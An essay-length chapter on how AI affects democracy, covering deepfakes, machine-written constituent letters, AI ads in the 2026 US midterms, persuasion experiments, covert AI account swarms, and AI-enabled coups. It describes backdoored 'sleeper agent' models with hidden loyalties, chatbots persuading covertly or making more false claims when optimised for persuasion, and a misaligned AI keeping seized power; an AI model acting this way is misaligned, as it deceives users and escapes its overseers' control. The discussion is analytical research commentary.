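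In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, reported finding links to sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress. Twenty-five were women, about one in six of the women in Congress. The figures do not measure how many women have left politics or decided not to enter it because of deepfakes. If deepfakes keep women from standing, voters have fewer candidates to choose from, but an election study would miss this harm because a woman who never stands cannot lose votes.

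### Letters from citizens who do not exist

Fake letters from citizens can mislead officials between elections. In 2017 the FCC asked the public about its plan to change the net neutrality rules, which require internet companies to treat all traffic equally, and received 21.7 million comments. An organised campaign against net neutrality produced more than eight million of them, and one student used a simple program to send about seven million in favour. Officials noticed because only 6% of the comments were unique. Seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, or about 8.2 million comments.

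A language model removes that clue by wording each comment differently. Eight million comments of 200 tokens come to 1.6 billion tokens. Small models' output costs more than their input, but even at 40 cents per million tokens, the text would cost only $640.

Kreps and Kriner tested whether politicians' offices would notice such letters, in an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave these as examples to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, and had it write new ones. A program then sent 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators, an average of four or five each. The researchers compared how often the offices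 replied to each kind, assuming that a busy office would not answer a letter clearly written by a machine.

Overall, legislators replied to the machine's letters only two percentage points less often than to the students' letters. On gun control and health care, the response rates were nearly identical. On education, the machine's letters got a slightly higher response rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their response rate was about four points lower.

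A reply doesn't prove that anyone in the office believed the letter, let alone that it influenced a vote in the legislature, because staff may send everyone a standard answer. The two-point gap is also hard to judge without the overall response rate. It would be very small if offices answered half of their mail, but it would equal a fifth of all replies if they answered a tenth. The experiment does show that many offices spent time on letters from constituents who did not exist.

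GPT-3 also made mistakes that today's models would rarely make. One letter began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Others had no local details, and some legislators had so few constituents that they could spot a false name. A lobbyist with a better model and a public list of voters could add local details and use real names.

Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely less on the volume of mail and more on polls and town meetings. They also mention software that recognises machine-written text with almost 90% accuracy. If such a program wrongly rejected 10% of human letters, an office that received 1,000 of them would ignore 100 real people. The program would also reject letters from citizens who had asked a chatbot for help, perhaps because they are not fluent in English. The office mainly needs to know whether the sender is a constituent, but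 people who have to prove their identity before they can complain may be less willing to criticise the government. Evening town meetings also exclude people who work at that time.

### The US midterms of November 2026

AI advertising was almost absent from the American campaigns of 2024 but common in those of 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. By May 2026, it had found 33 advertisements made at least partly with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. The group's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) raised the count to 164 in early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the totals at 220 advertisements and more than $137 million by 11 October.

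After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total was more than 3,000 times that of 2024, and that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The growth is real, but the ratio is unreliable because the 2024 figure was so small. If researchers had missed another $450,000 in 2024, the increase would be less than 400-fold. AdImpact had projected in 2025 that campaigns would spend about $10.8 billion on advertising in the two years up to the midterms, and $187 million is less than 2% of that.

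AI did not reduce these costs, which are for showing the advertisements. Some campaigns used it to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, with a generated scene. But in Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton ran an advertisement in which a fake James Talarico, his Democratic opponent, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a monologue on God and gender that Talarico never gave. In New York, a video showed Governor Kathy Hochul gardening with Mayor Zohran Mamdani while they plotted to raise the cost of living. Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, suggests that campaigns now want people to watch and share such absurd scenes as much as they want to change minds.

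Most of the advertisements did not disclose their use of AI. In the September count, 69% had no disclaimer, and these made up 78% of the spending, or about $62 million. The share was still above 70% in October. No federal law required a label, and *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reported that state laws had not stopped undisclosed advertisements. A missing label does much more harm when an advertisement shows an opponent giving a fabricated monologue than when it shows a handshake, because viewers who have learned to expect labels may take the monologue for a real recording. All the totals are probably too low, because the researchers could include only advertisements that carried a disclaimer or that journalists, AdImpact or their own staff had identified.

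Talarico won the Texas seat although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists, whose party lost heavily, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The results make it unlikely that AI advertisements gave the Republicans a large advantage, but don't rule out a smaller one. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and Paxton might have lost by more without the fake monologue. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show an AI advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and a conventional one in others, then compare the votes.

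Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that a false claim may influence voters even when they recognise that the video is AI-generated. He also expects candidates to spend more time denying things they never said, and some voters to stop believing anything. The spending figures do not measure these effects, and they leave out chatbots that argue with voters in private.

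## 2024 to 2026: machines that persuade in conversation

Yoshua Bengio told Bloomberg Podcasts that studies show AI getting better than people at changing minds, and that using this skill on political opinions would be like "shaking the foundations" of democracy (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI persuasion*). In September 2026 he went further, saying he feared that AI agents could form a connection with individuals and persuade them to act in ways that suit the agent but may not be good for everyone else (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

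The Bloomberg remark is about people who use AI to win arguments, which researchers have tested in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. None of those experiments examined an AI with aims of its own, the subject of the September remark.

Chatbots that persuade voters could endanger democracy if people don't know who is speaking or whether the claims are true, or if one side has far more persuaders than the other. Changing someone's mind isn't necessarily harmful, since elections depend on persuasion.

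### Why a conversation differs from a leaflet

A campaign writing a leaflet has to guess what voters are thinking. A leaflet promising that a new bypass will cut traffic doesn't address the concerns of a voter who is worried about the cost. A chatbot can ask what bothers the voter, respond about the cost, and then discuss noise if the voter brings it up.

Canvassers have always done this, but each can talk to only one household at a time. At £12 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in wages. A chatbot that writes six replies of 300 words produces about 2,400 tokens, which cost six cents even at $25 per million tokens. It can also hold thousands of these conversations at once.

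Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had some participants read a 200-word argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o and others discuss an issue with the model. The conversation changed opinions by 2.9 percentage points more than the text did, a 41% larger effect. With the larger GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues deserve more weight because they had almost 77,000 participants and could detect smaller differences. But even in those experiments, a short text had about 70% of the effect of a conversation.

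### The experiments of 2025

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person debated another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

When GPT-4 had these details, the odds of people agreeing more with its side were 81% higher than when their opponent was a human without them. The 81% is the increase in odds, not the share of people GPT-4 converted. When GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64% of the time. The average gain was 0.36 on a five-point scale, or nine points on a scale from 0 to 100.

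The true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. Without the personal details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people. The format also matters, because the researchers assigned each participant a side, and arguing for a position tends to harden people's views. Views hardened in every condition except the one with the personalised GPT-4. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the debate, so they could not tell how long the change lasted.

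Hackenburg and colleagues found much less benefit from personal information. In their experiments it added 0.43 percentage points on average and never more than one. Salvi and colleagues had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more than it does for a model that can write longer replies.

In the larger study, British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 percentage points. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

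Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. Before the American election of 2024, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 citizens to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, reported that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect across the whole American experiment at about two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100, and said about a third of it remained after a month. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections, and opposition supporters there moved by up to ten points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

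Vargiu and Nai compare this with political advertising, which realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But a rise in support for a candidate does not necessarily change a vote. A Trump supporter whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 still votes for Trump. The share of people who say they would now vote differently is a more useful measure. Rand put it at roughly one in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

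### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional claim that a fact-checker could check was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change.

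The researchers then trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to teach a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The score did not reward accuracy. The method made the open models they tested 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points.

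The trade-off was larger between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. But when the researchers trained models to imitate 9,000 persuasive conversations, the models became more accurate and not noticeably more persuasive.

False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. It seems more likely that the most persuasive chatbots are less accurate because they have to keep producing claims and run out of well-supported ones. At the most persuasive settings, the chatbots made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false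 claims per conversation instead of about one, and more than 15 accurate claims instead of about five.

The reward model also made a small open model, with eight billion adjustable numbers, as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a political party or a foreign agency could use one without any company's permission, and no company could switch it off.

### Against champion debaters and canvassers

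Bengio's claim that AI persuades better than people has held up well for written conversation. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than they did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

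Speed explains most of the AI's advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The experiment may overstate the gap, because the researchers disabled pasting, and a real campaign could give its staff prepared answers to paste.

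Whether people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore do best to use its chatbots shortly before the vote.

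AI can also get people to act, at least when acting is easy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate project, with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue worked worst of the eight strategies, although it still added 16.2 points. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, so studies of opinion may miss one of AI's main political uses, which is getting supporters to act. But voting usually takes more effort than signing a petition, which takes a minute.

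Many of the same researchers worked on these projects. Rand, for example, worked on both the 2025 British study and the study on candidates. The results are therefore less independent than the number of papers suggests.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views without their noticing. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, the assistant began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. Other participants kept the normal assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

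The openly persuasive conversation changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed it by about one point, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7. A more sensitive index of three questions showed an effect, but only a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The main obstacle was that people rarely talked about anything related to basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had heard their assistant mention it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but that share still reached only 60%.

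Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy. Their case is strong for topics that users seldom raise. But the average participant in the hidden-persuasion group had only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, so the experiment provides little evidence about frequent repetition. The chatbot also had to bring up the subject itself, whereas in the week before an election millions of people may ask which party would lower their taxes, and a company could try to influence them just by slanting the answer.

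The result also bears on Bengio's fear of agents that form a personal connection. Participants' trust in the assistant rose slightly during the first four weeks, but not enough to make its hidden arguments effective. People who talk to a chatbot every evening about their problems may trust it much more.

### From percentage points to votes

Suppose a million people vote and candidate A is on course to lose by 495,000 votes to 505,000. To win, A needs 5,001 of B's supporters to switch. A's campaign offers voters a chatbot as effective as those in the American experiment, where about one participant in 25 reported a change in how they intended to vote. Assume, generously, that every change is a switch from B to A.

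| Situation | Net switches to A |
|---|---|
| Every voter talks to A's chatbot | 40,000 |
| Only 5% of voters talk to it | 2,000 |
| A third of that effect lasts until election day | 667 |
| B's chatbot also reaches 4% of voters and works equally well | 133 |

Candidate A wins easily if every voter talks to A's chatbot and no other chatbot competes with it. With a competing chatbot and a realistic number of users, A loses by almost as much as before. The 50,000 conversations would cost A only $3,000 at six cents each, so the difficulty is finding 50,000 people who want to discuss politics with a candidate's chatbot.

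The company behind a popular assistant doesn't have this difficulty. If 600,000 of the voters use the assistant and hidden persuasion moves one in a hundred of them to A, A gains 6,000 votes and wins. A weak effect on many existing users can therefore matter more than a strong effect on a few volunteers. The one-point effect is uncertain, and the people in that experiment were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. But B's campaign is not part of those conversations and may not know they are happening.

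### Swarms that imitate public agreement

A campaign that cannot get people to talk to its chatbot can send AI into conversations people are already having. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI agents that cooperate while imitating how people interact. Rand, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa co-authored the 2025 version.

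Each account in such a swarm could have a life story and a memory of its earlier posts. One might pose as a retired nurse and write about football and recipes for several weeks. When the target topic comes up, a few accounts express the same doubt in different words, and another disagrees at first and then pretends to be persuaded. Software records which posts attract replies, and the other accounts imitate those posts.

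The purpose is to make an opinion look popular. Suppose 20 residents discuss a housing plan on a local forum, and 14 of them oppose it. If a swarm adds 20 fake supporters, the plan seems to lead 26 to 14. Some real opponents may then keep quiet because they think they are outnumbered, even though nobody has answered their arguments. The agents also avoid the repeated wording that exposed the fake net neutrality comments.

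The evidence that swarms already operate is incomplete. The 2026 study of debaters by Hackenburg and colleagues cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with the public. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its model Claude to run more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X. Claude chose which posts each account should like, share or comment on, but people set the political aims, and none of the content went viral.

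Researchers at the University of Zurich showed that AI accounts can go unnoticed. From November 2024 they secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in a debating forum on Reddit, some under invented identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor. The moderators found out only when the researchers told them, and many users were furious.

Neither case involved a swarm that ran itself, and neither shows an effect on an election. As with deepfakes, the lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring. Websites can make swarms harder to run by checking that each account belongs to a real person, though these checks would deter some critics of the government from posting, just as they would deter some from writing to legislators.

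### Who decides what a chatbot says about politics

Many people now ask chatbots about politics of their own accord. In a British survey, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election.

The owner of a chatbot can influence its answers through training or the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users noticed at once because the remarks were out of place, but they would have had much more trouble noticing a chatbot that mentioned one party's scandals slightly more often than the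 other's.

Governments also influence chatbots' answers. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, but officials decide what counts as neutral, so companies that want government contracts have a reason to please them.

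A chatbot can also have a slant that nobody chose. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though they were told to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the cause may be an imbalance in what the models "know".

Suspicion gives users some protection against manipulation by chatbots, but it also makes them less receptive to true statements. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less convincing to those who thought it was politically biased. A politician who tells supporters that every chatbot is biased makes it harder for chatbots to manipulate them or to correct their false beliefs.

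### Correcting false beliefs and finding common ground

The same ability to answer each person's objections can weaken false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then responded to those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials, larger than the effect of their own openly persuasive conversation. Costello and colleagues later showed that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on what the operator tells the model to argue.

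Chatbots can also inform voters without trying to persuade them. In experiments, Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to one increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) argues that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and their own earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. If this works, it will give politicians less reason to use bad arguments. But it will work only if the agent is not slanted, and people may prefer one that finds fault mainly with the other side.

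Other systems help people talk to each other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested changes to messages during divisive political conversations online. The writer could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy, which is good here because the assistant improved the conversation without taking a side.

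In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked small groups of British participants to write down their opinions on a divisive question. A language model drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it after the participants criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

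Few governments use such systems for real decisions. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, lists 13 possible uses, from comparing party programmes to helping citizens draft laws, but says that the potential is largely unrealised. One reason he gives is that researchers know much better how to judge a translation than a summary of a political debate. For example, if 900 people at a public consultation want a new road and 30 want to save the houses in its path, a summary could describe the majority view accurately and still leave out the people who would lose their homes.

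## 2025 and 2026: power in few hands

Governments listen to their citizens partly because they need them. A ruler's decisions take effect only when soldiers, officials and workers carry them out, and those people can refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, drove out Germany's elected government and made the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

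The same thing happened faster in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and a special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law.

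Refusal doesn't always help democracy. Kapp's troops could take Berlin because the German army would not fire on them. Often soldiers obey and shoot at crowds. But rulers have always had to consider that soldiers and officials might refuse orders, and AI that did their work would remove that possibility. Russell made this point about autonomous weapons in 2019, and other researchers have since extended it to the whole state.

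Suppose a plot needs 500 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real people don't decide independently, because each watches what the others are doing, and exposing a plot doesn't always stop it, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer who might object.

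Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so they will usually respond to an order in the same way. Whoever trains or instructs the model therefore makes one decision for thousands of drones or clerks. This could also protect democracy. If a model reliably refused unlawful orders, nobody could frighten or bribe individual copies into obeying. Whether shared weights threaten or protect democracy depends largely on who decides what the model refuses to do.

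### How a few people could seize power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought examine AI that matches or beats the best human experts at skills useful in a coup, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They name three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson discussed the paper at length in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46* (2025).

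The simplest risk is that AI systems are made loyal to one leader. Officials and officers in many countries swear an oath to the constitution, and most of them have some idea of what an unlawful order looks like. An AI system has only the loyalties that its training and instructions give it. A head of government could demand systems that obey every order from the top, and the demand might look like ordinary military discipline.

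A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice. An executive, or a spy with access to training, could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve that person when an opportunity came. An army that bought the model would then be partly under that person's command. Models increasingly help build their successors, so the model could also pass its loyalty on to later ones.

Researchers have already made part of this work in the laboratory. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But auditors can sometimes find a hidden aim. In 2025 Anthropic challenged four teams to discover a model's secret objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training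 data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Most customers of a company that keeps its model's weights secret also can only talk to the model.

In July 2025, users noticed a cruder loyalty in Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Its displayed searches showed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had been looking for its maker's views to align itself with them, and changed its instructions. If that explanation is right, the behaviour could have arisen without anyone ordering it.

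Exclusive access to the strongest AI could let a small group out-plan and out-hack everybody else, even if its lead were short. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI starts doing most AI research, and research speeds up tenfold. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as would have taken five years at the old speed. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the real speedup may be much smaller because researchers also need chips and time to run experiments.

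### A president who will not leave office

Suppose a president expects to lose the next election and starts to prepare three years ahead.

| Stage | What the president does | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells ministries to hand routine work to AI agents and the army to buy autonomous drones | Legislators, who can refuse the money unless several companies supply the systems and all the systems refuse unlawful orders |
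| 2 | Secretly orders a change in the systems' instructions, so that they put the president's orders above the law | Engineers who refuse to make the change or report it, and inspectors who can read the instructions |
| 3 | Dismisses officials and officers whose work AI now does | Courts, if dismissed staff can sue, and legislators, who can require people to command armed units |
| 4 | Uses the strongest model to find legal pretexts and to work out which opponents to bribe or threaten | Opposition parties, judges and journalists, if they have comparable AI |
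| 5 | Loses the election, calls it fraudulent and orders drones to surround parliament | The remaining soldiers, a company that can still switch off its model, and crowds in the street |

The best chance to stop this president comes at the second stage, when a few engineers could do it without risking their lives. But hardly anyone outside the project would know there was anything to stop. By the fifth stage, few people can do anything, even though everyone knows. South Korea could wait until the fifth stage because the soldiers at its parliament were human and could refuse orders.

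Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore focus on the early stages. They want companies and governments to agree on rules against AI that helps with coups, to audit models for hidden loyalties, and to share access to the strongest systems among several institutions. However, these rules give a company a veto over the elected government if it defines which orders a model treats as unlawful and can switch the model off.

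The scenario is still some way off. No army could replace most of its soldiers today, and the machines would need people to repair them and run the power stations. But a plotter would only have to replace the people whose refusal would matter, such as the units around the capital. Competition is a stronger protection. As long as several companies have models of similar strength, a president who captures one company faces opponents who can use the others' models.

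Timnit Gebru, who tested face classification with Joy Buolamwini in 2018, largely rejects this kind of warning. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses company heads of marketing faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and of lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She thinks claims of existential risk are overblown and help the industry capture its regulators. But a government can use unreliable software to get rid of officials who might object, even if an unreliable army would be a poor tool for a coup. The Dutch benefits scandal did not involve superintelligence. Her complaint about liability also supports the warning about power, since executives whom no court can hold liable already escape one of the usual checks.

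In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, people also debated whether a coup by humans would at least make an AI takeover less likely. One commenter argued that it would make a takeover easier, because people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power and cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself, so even plotters who don't care about democracy have reason to worry.

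### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Citizens could also lose the power to refuse without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small steps, with no sudden advance in AI and no hostile machines. Hadshar has since argued that gradual changes could be just as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power.

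Each step makes sense to the people who take it. A company replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so and now charge less, and a ministry replaces its clerks because the public is tired of waiting. Anyone who declines falls behind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and states have served human interests partly because they depended on human work, and that votes and laws alone may be too weak to keep them doing so.

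Taxes show how the dependence works. Suppose a government collects 100 billion a year, with 80 billion from 20 million workers and 20 billion from ordinary companies. AI then takes over much of the work. The workers now pay 20 billion, five AI companies pay 12 billion each, and the other companies still pay 20 billion. A year-long strike by a million workers would have cost the government 4 billion before the change, but would now cost it 1 billion. Losing one AI company would cost it 12 billion a year. Workers can still strike and vote, but the finance minister has good reason to put the company's concerns ahead of theirs.

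Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to others. A company with enough leverage could obtain favourable laws, then use its profits to pay for media that make those laws popular.

Oil states offer a partial test, because a government that lives on oil income doesn't need much from its taxpayers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries which depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a source of money that hardly depends on voters. But Norway still needs its nurses, teachers and soldiers, and no country has yet tried to stay democratic when it could do without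 most of its people's work.

Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Few of them work, but politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. So people can keep political influence without being economically useful, at least while workers expect to grow old themselves.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness, because a country where millions of people are losing their work and influence can expect strikes, bank failures and angry new governments, any of which could hold up the building of chip factories and data centres. A slow process gives people more chances to stop it. But a crisis can also speed up the loss of power, because a government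 at war will hand more decisions to machines if it thinks the enemy is doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues say the process could end in an existential catastrophe. That claim is much harder to establish than a loss of bargaining power, and democracy could suffer badly long before any such catastrophe.

### Unemployment and authoritarian politics

Hinton expects job losses to hurt democracy through ordinary elections. Ma (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* that Hinton forecasts mass unemployment and soaring profits, which he blames on "the capitalist system". Hinton has also warned that a wider gap between rich and poor creates fertile ground for fascism. People who have lost their income and standing may turn to a leader who promises to restore both and tells them who to blame.

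Senator Bernie Sanders questioned Geoffrey Hinton about jobs at Georgetown University on 18 November 2025, an event The Hoya covered in *Bernie Sanders, Nobel Laureate Warn Against AI Misuse, Potential Threats to Democracy*. Past inventions moved people from one kind of work to another. According to Georgetown University's *What I Learned From Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton’s Conversation on AI*, Hinton said that people who lose their jobs this time "won't have jobs to go to", because an AI as clever as they are could do any new job too.

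Economists would object that people can keep working even if AI is better at everything, because computing power is limited and companies will use it where it earns the most, leaving the rest of the work to people. They are right about jobs, but those jobs may pay little. If AI can do a person's daily work for $5, no employer will pay a person much more than $5 a day to do it.

Hinton's record of forecasting jobs is also poor. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Many countries are now short of radiologists. *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026) sets his newer forecast of mass unemployment beside the view of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Huang expects AI to transform every job and probably to bring a four-day week. Mass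 unemployment had not arrived by late 2026, and Hinton told Fore that nobody has any idea what will happen ten years from now, which is hard to reconcile with a confident forecast.

The political half of his argument has mixed support. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied elections in 20 democracies since 1870 and found that far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, for example from 10% to 13%. They found no similar shift after ordinary recessions, so unemployment by itself doesn't seem to be enough. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues found that in Germany before 1933, the unemployed turned more to the Communists, while the Nazis gained most among people who were poor but had work, such as shopkeepers. Mass unemployment might well destabilise a democracy, but nobody can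 say which party would benefit.

Unemployment would also weaken the check that stopped Kapp. People without jobs can still march, but they cannot strike.

### Who gets the strongest model

According to *Can Democracy Survive AI?* in the Journal of Democracy, the political theorist Danielle Allen and the economist Glen Weyl warn of two dangers: the collapse of democratic control over key functions of the state, and the concentration of political and economic power in few hands. A remedy for one can make the other worse. For example, letting anyone download a model that is good at hacking may allow criminals to shut down the tax office, but if one company keeps the model to itself, that company can decide which tax offices to protect. The two dangers can also arise together, as when a government lets a single company run its benefit system and then cannot manage without it.

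Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos. The company said the model had found thousands of software flaws that the programs' makers didn't know about. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that Anthropic gave access only to a small group of firms, so they could repair vital systems before attackers had similar tools. All the firms in the first group were American technology companies. The Bank of England had to press for access on behalf of British banks, and the model dominated discussions at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

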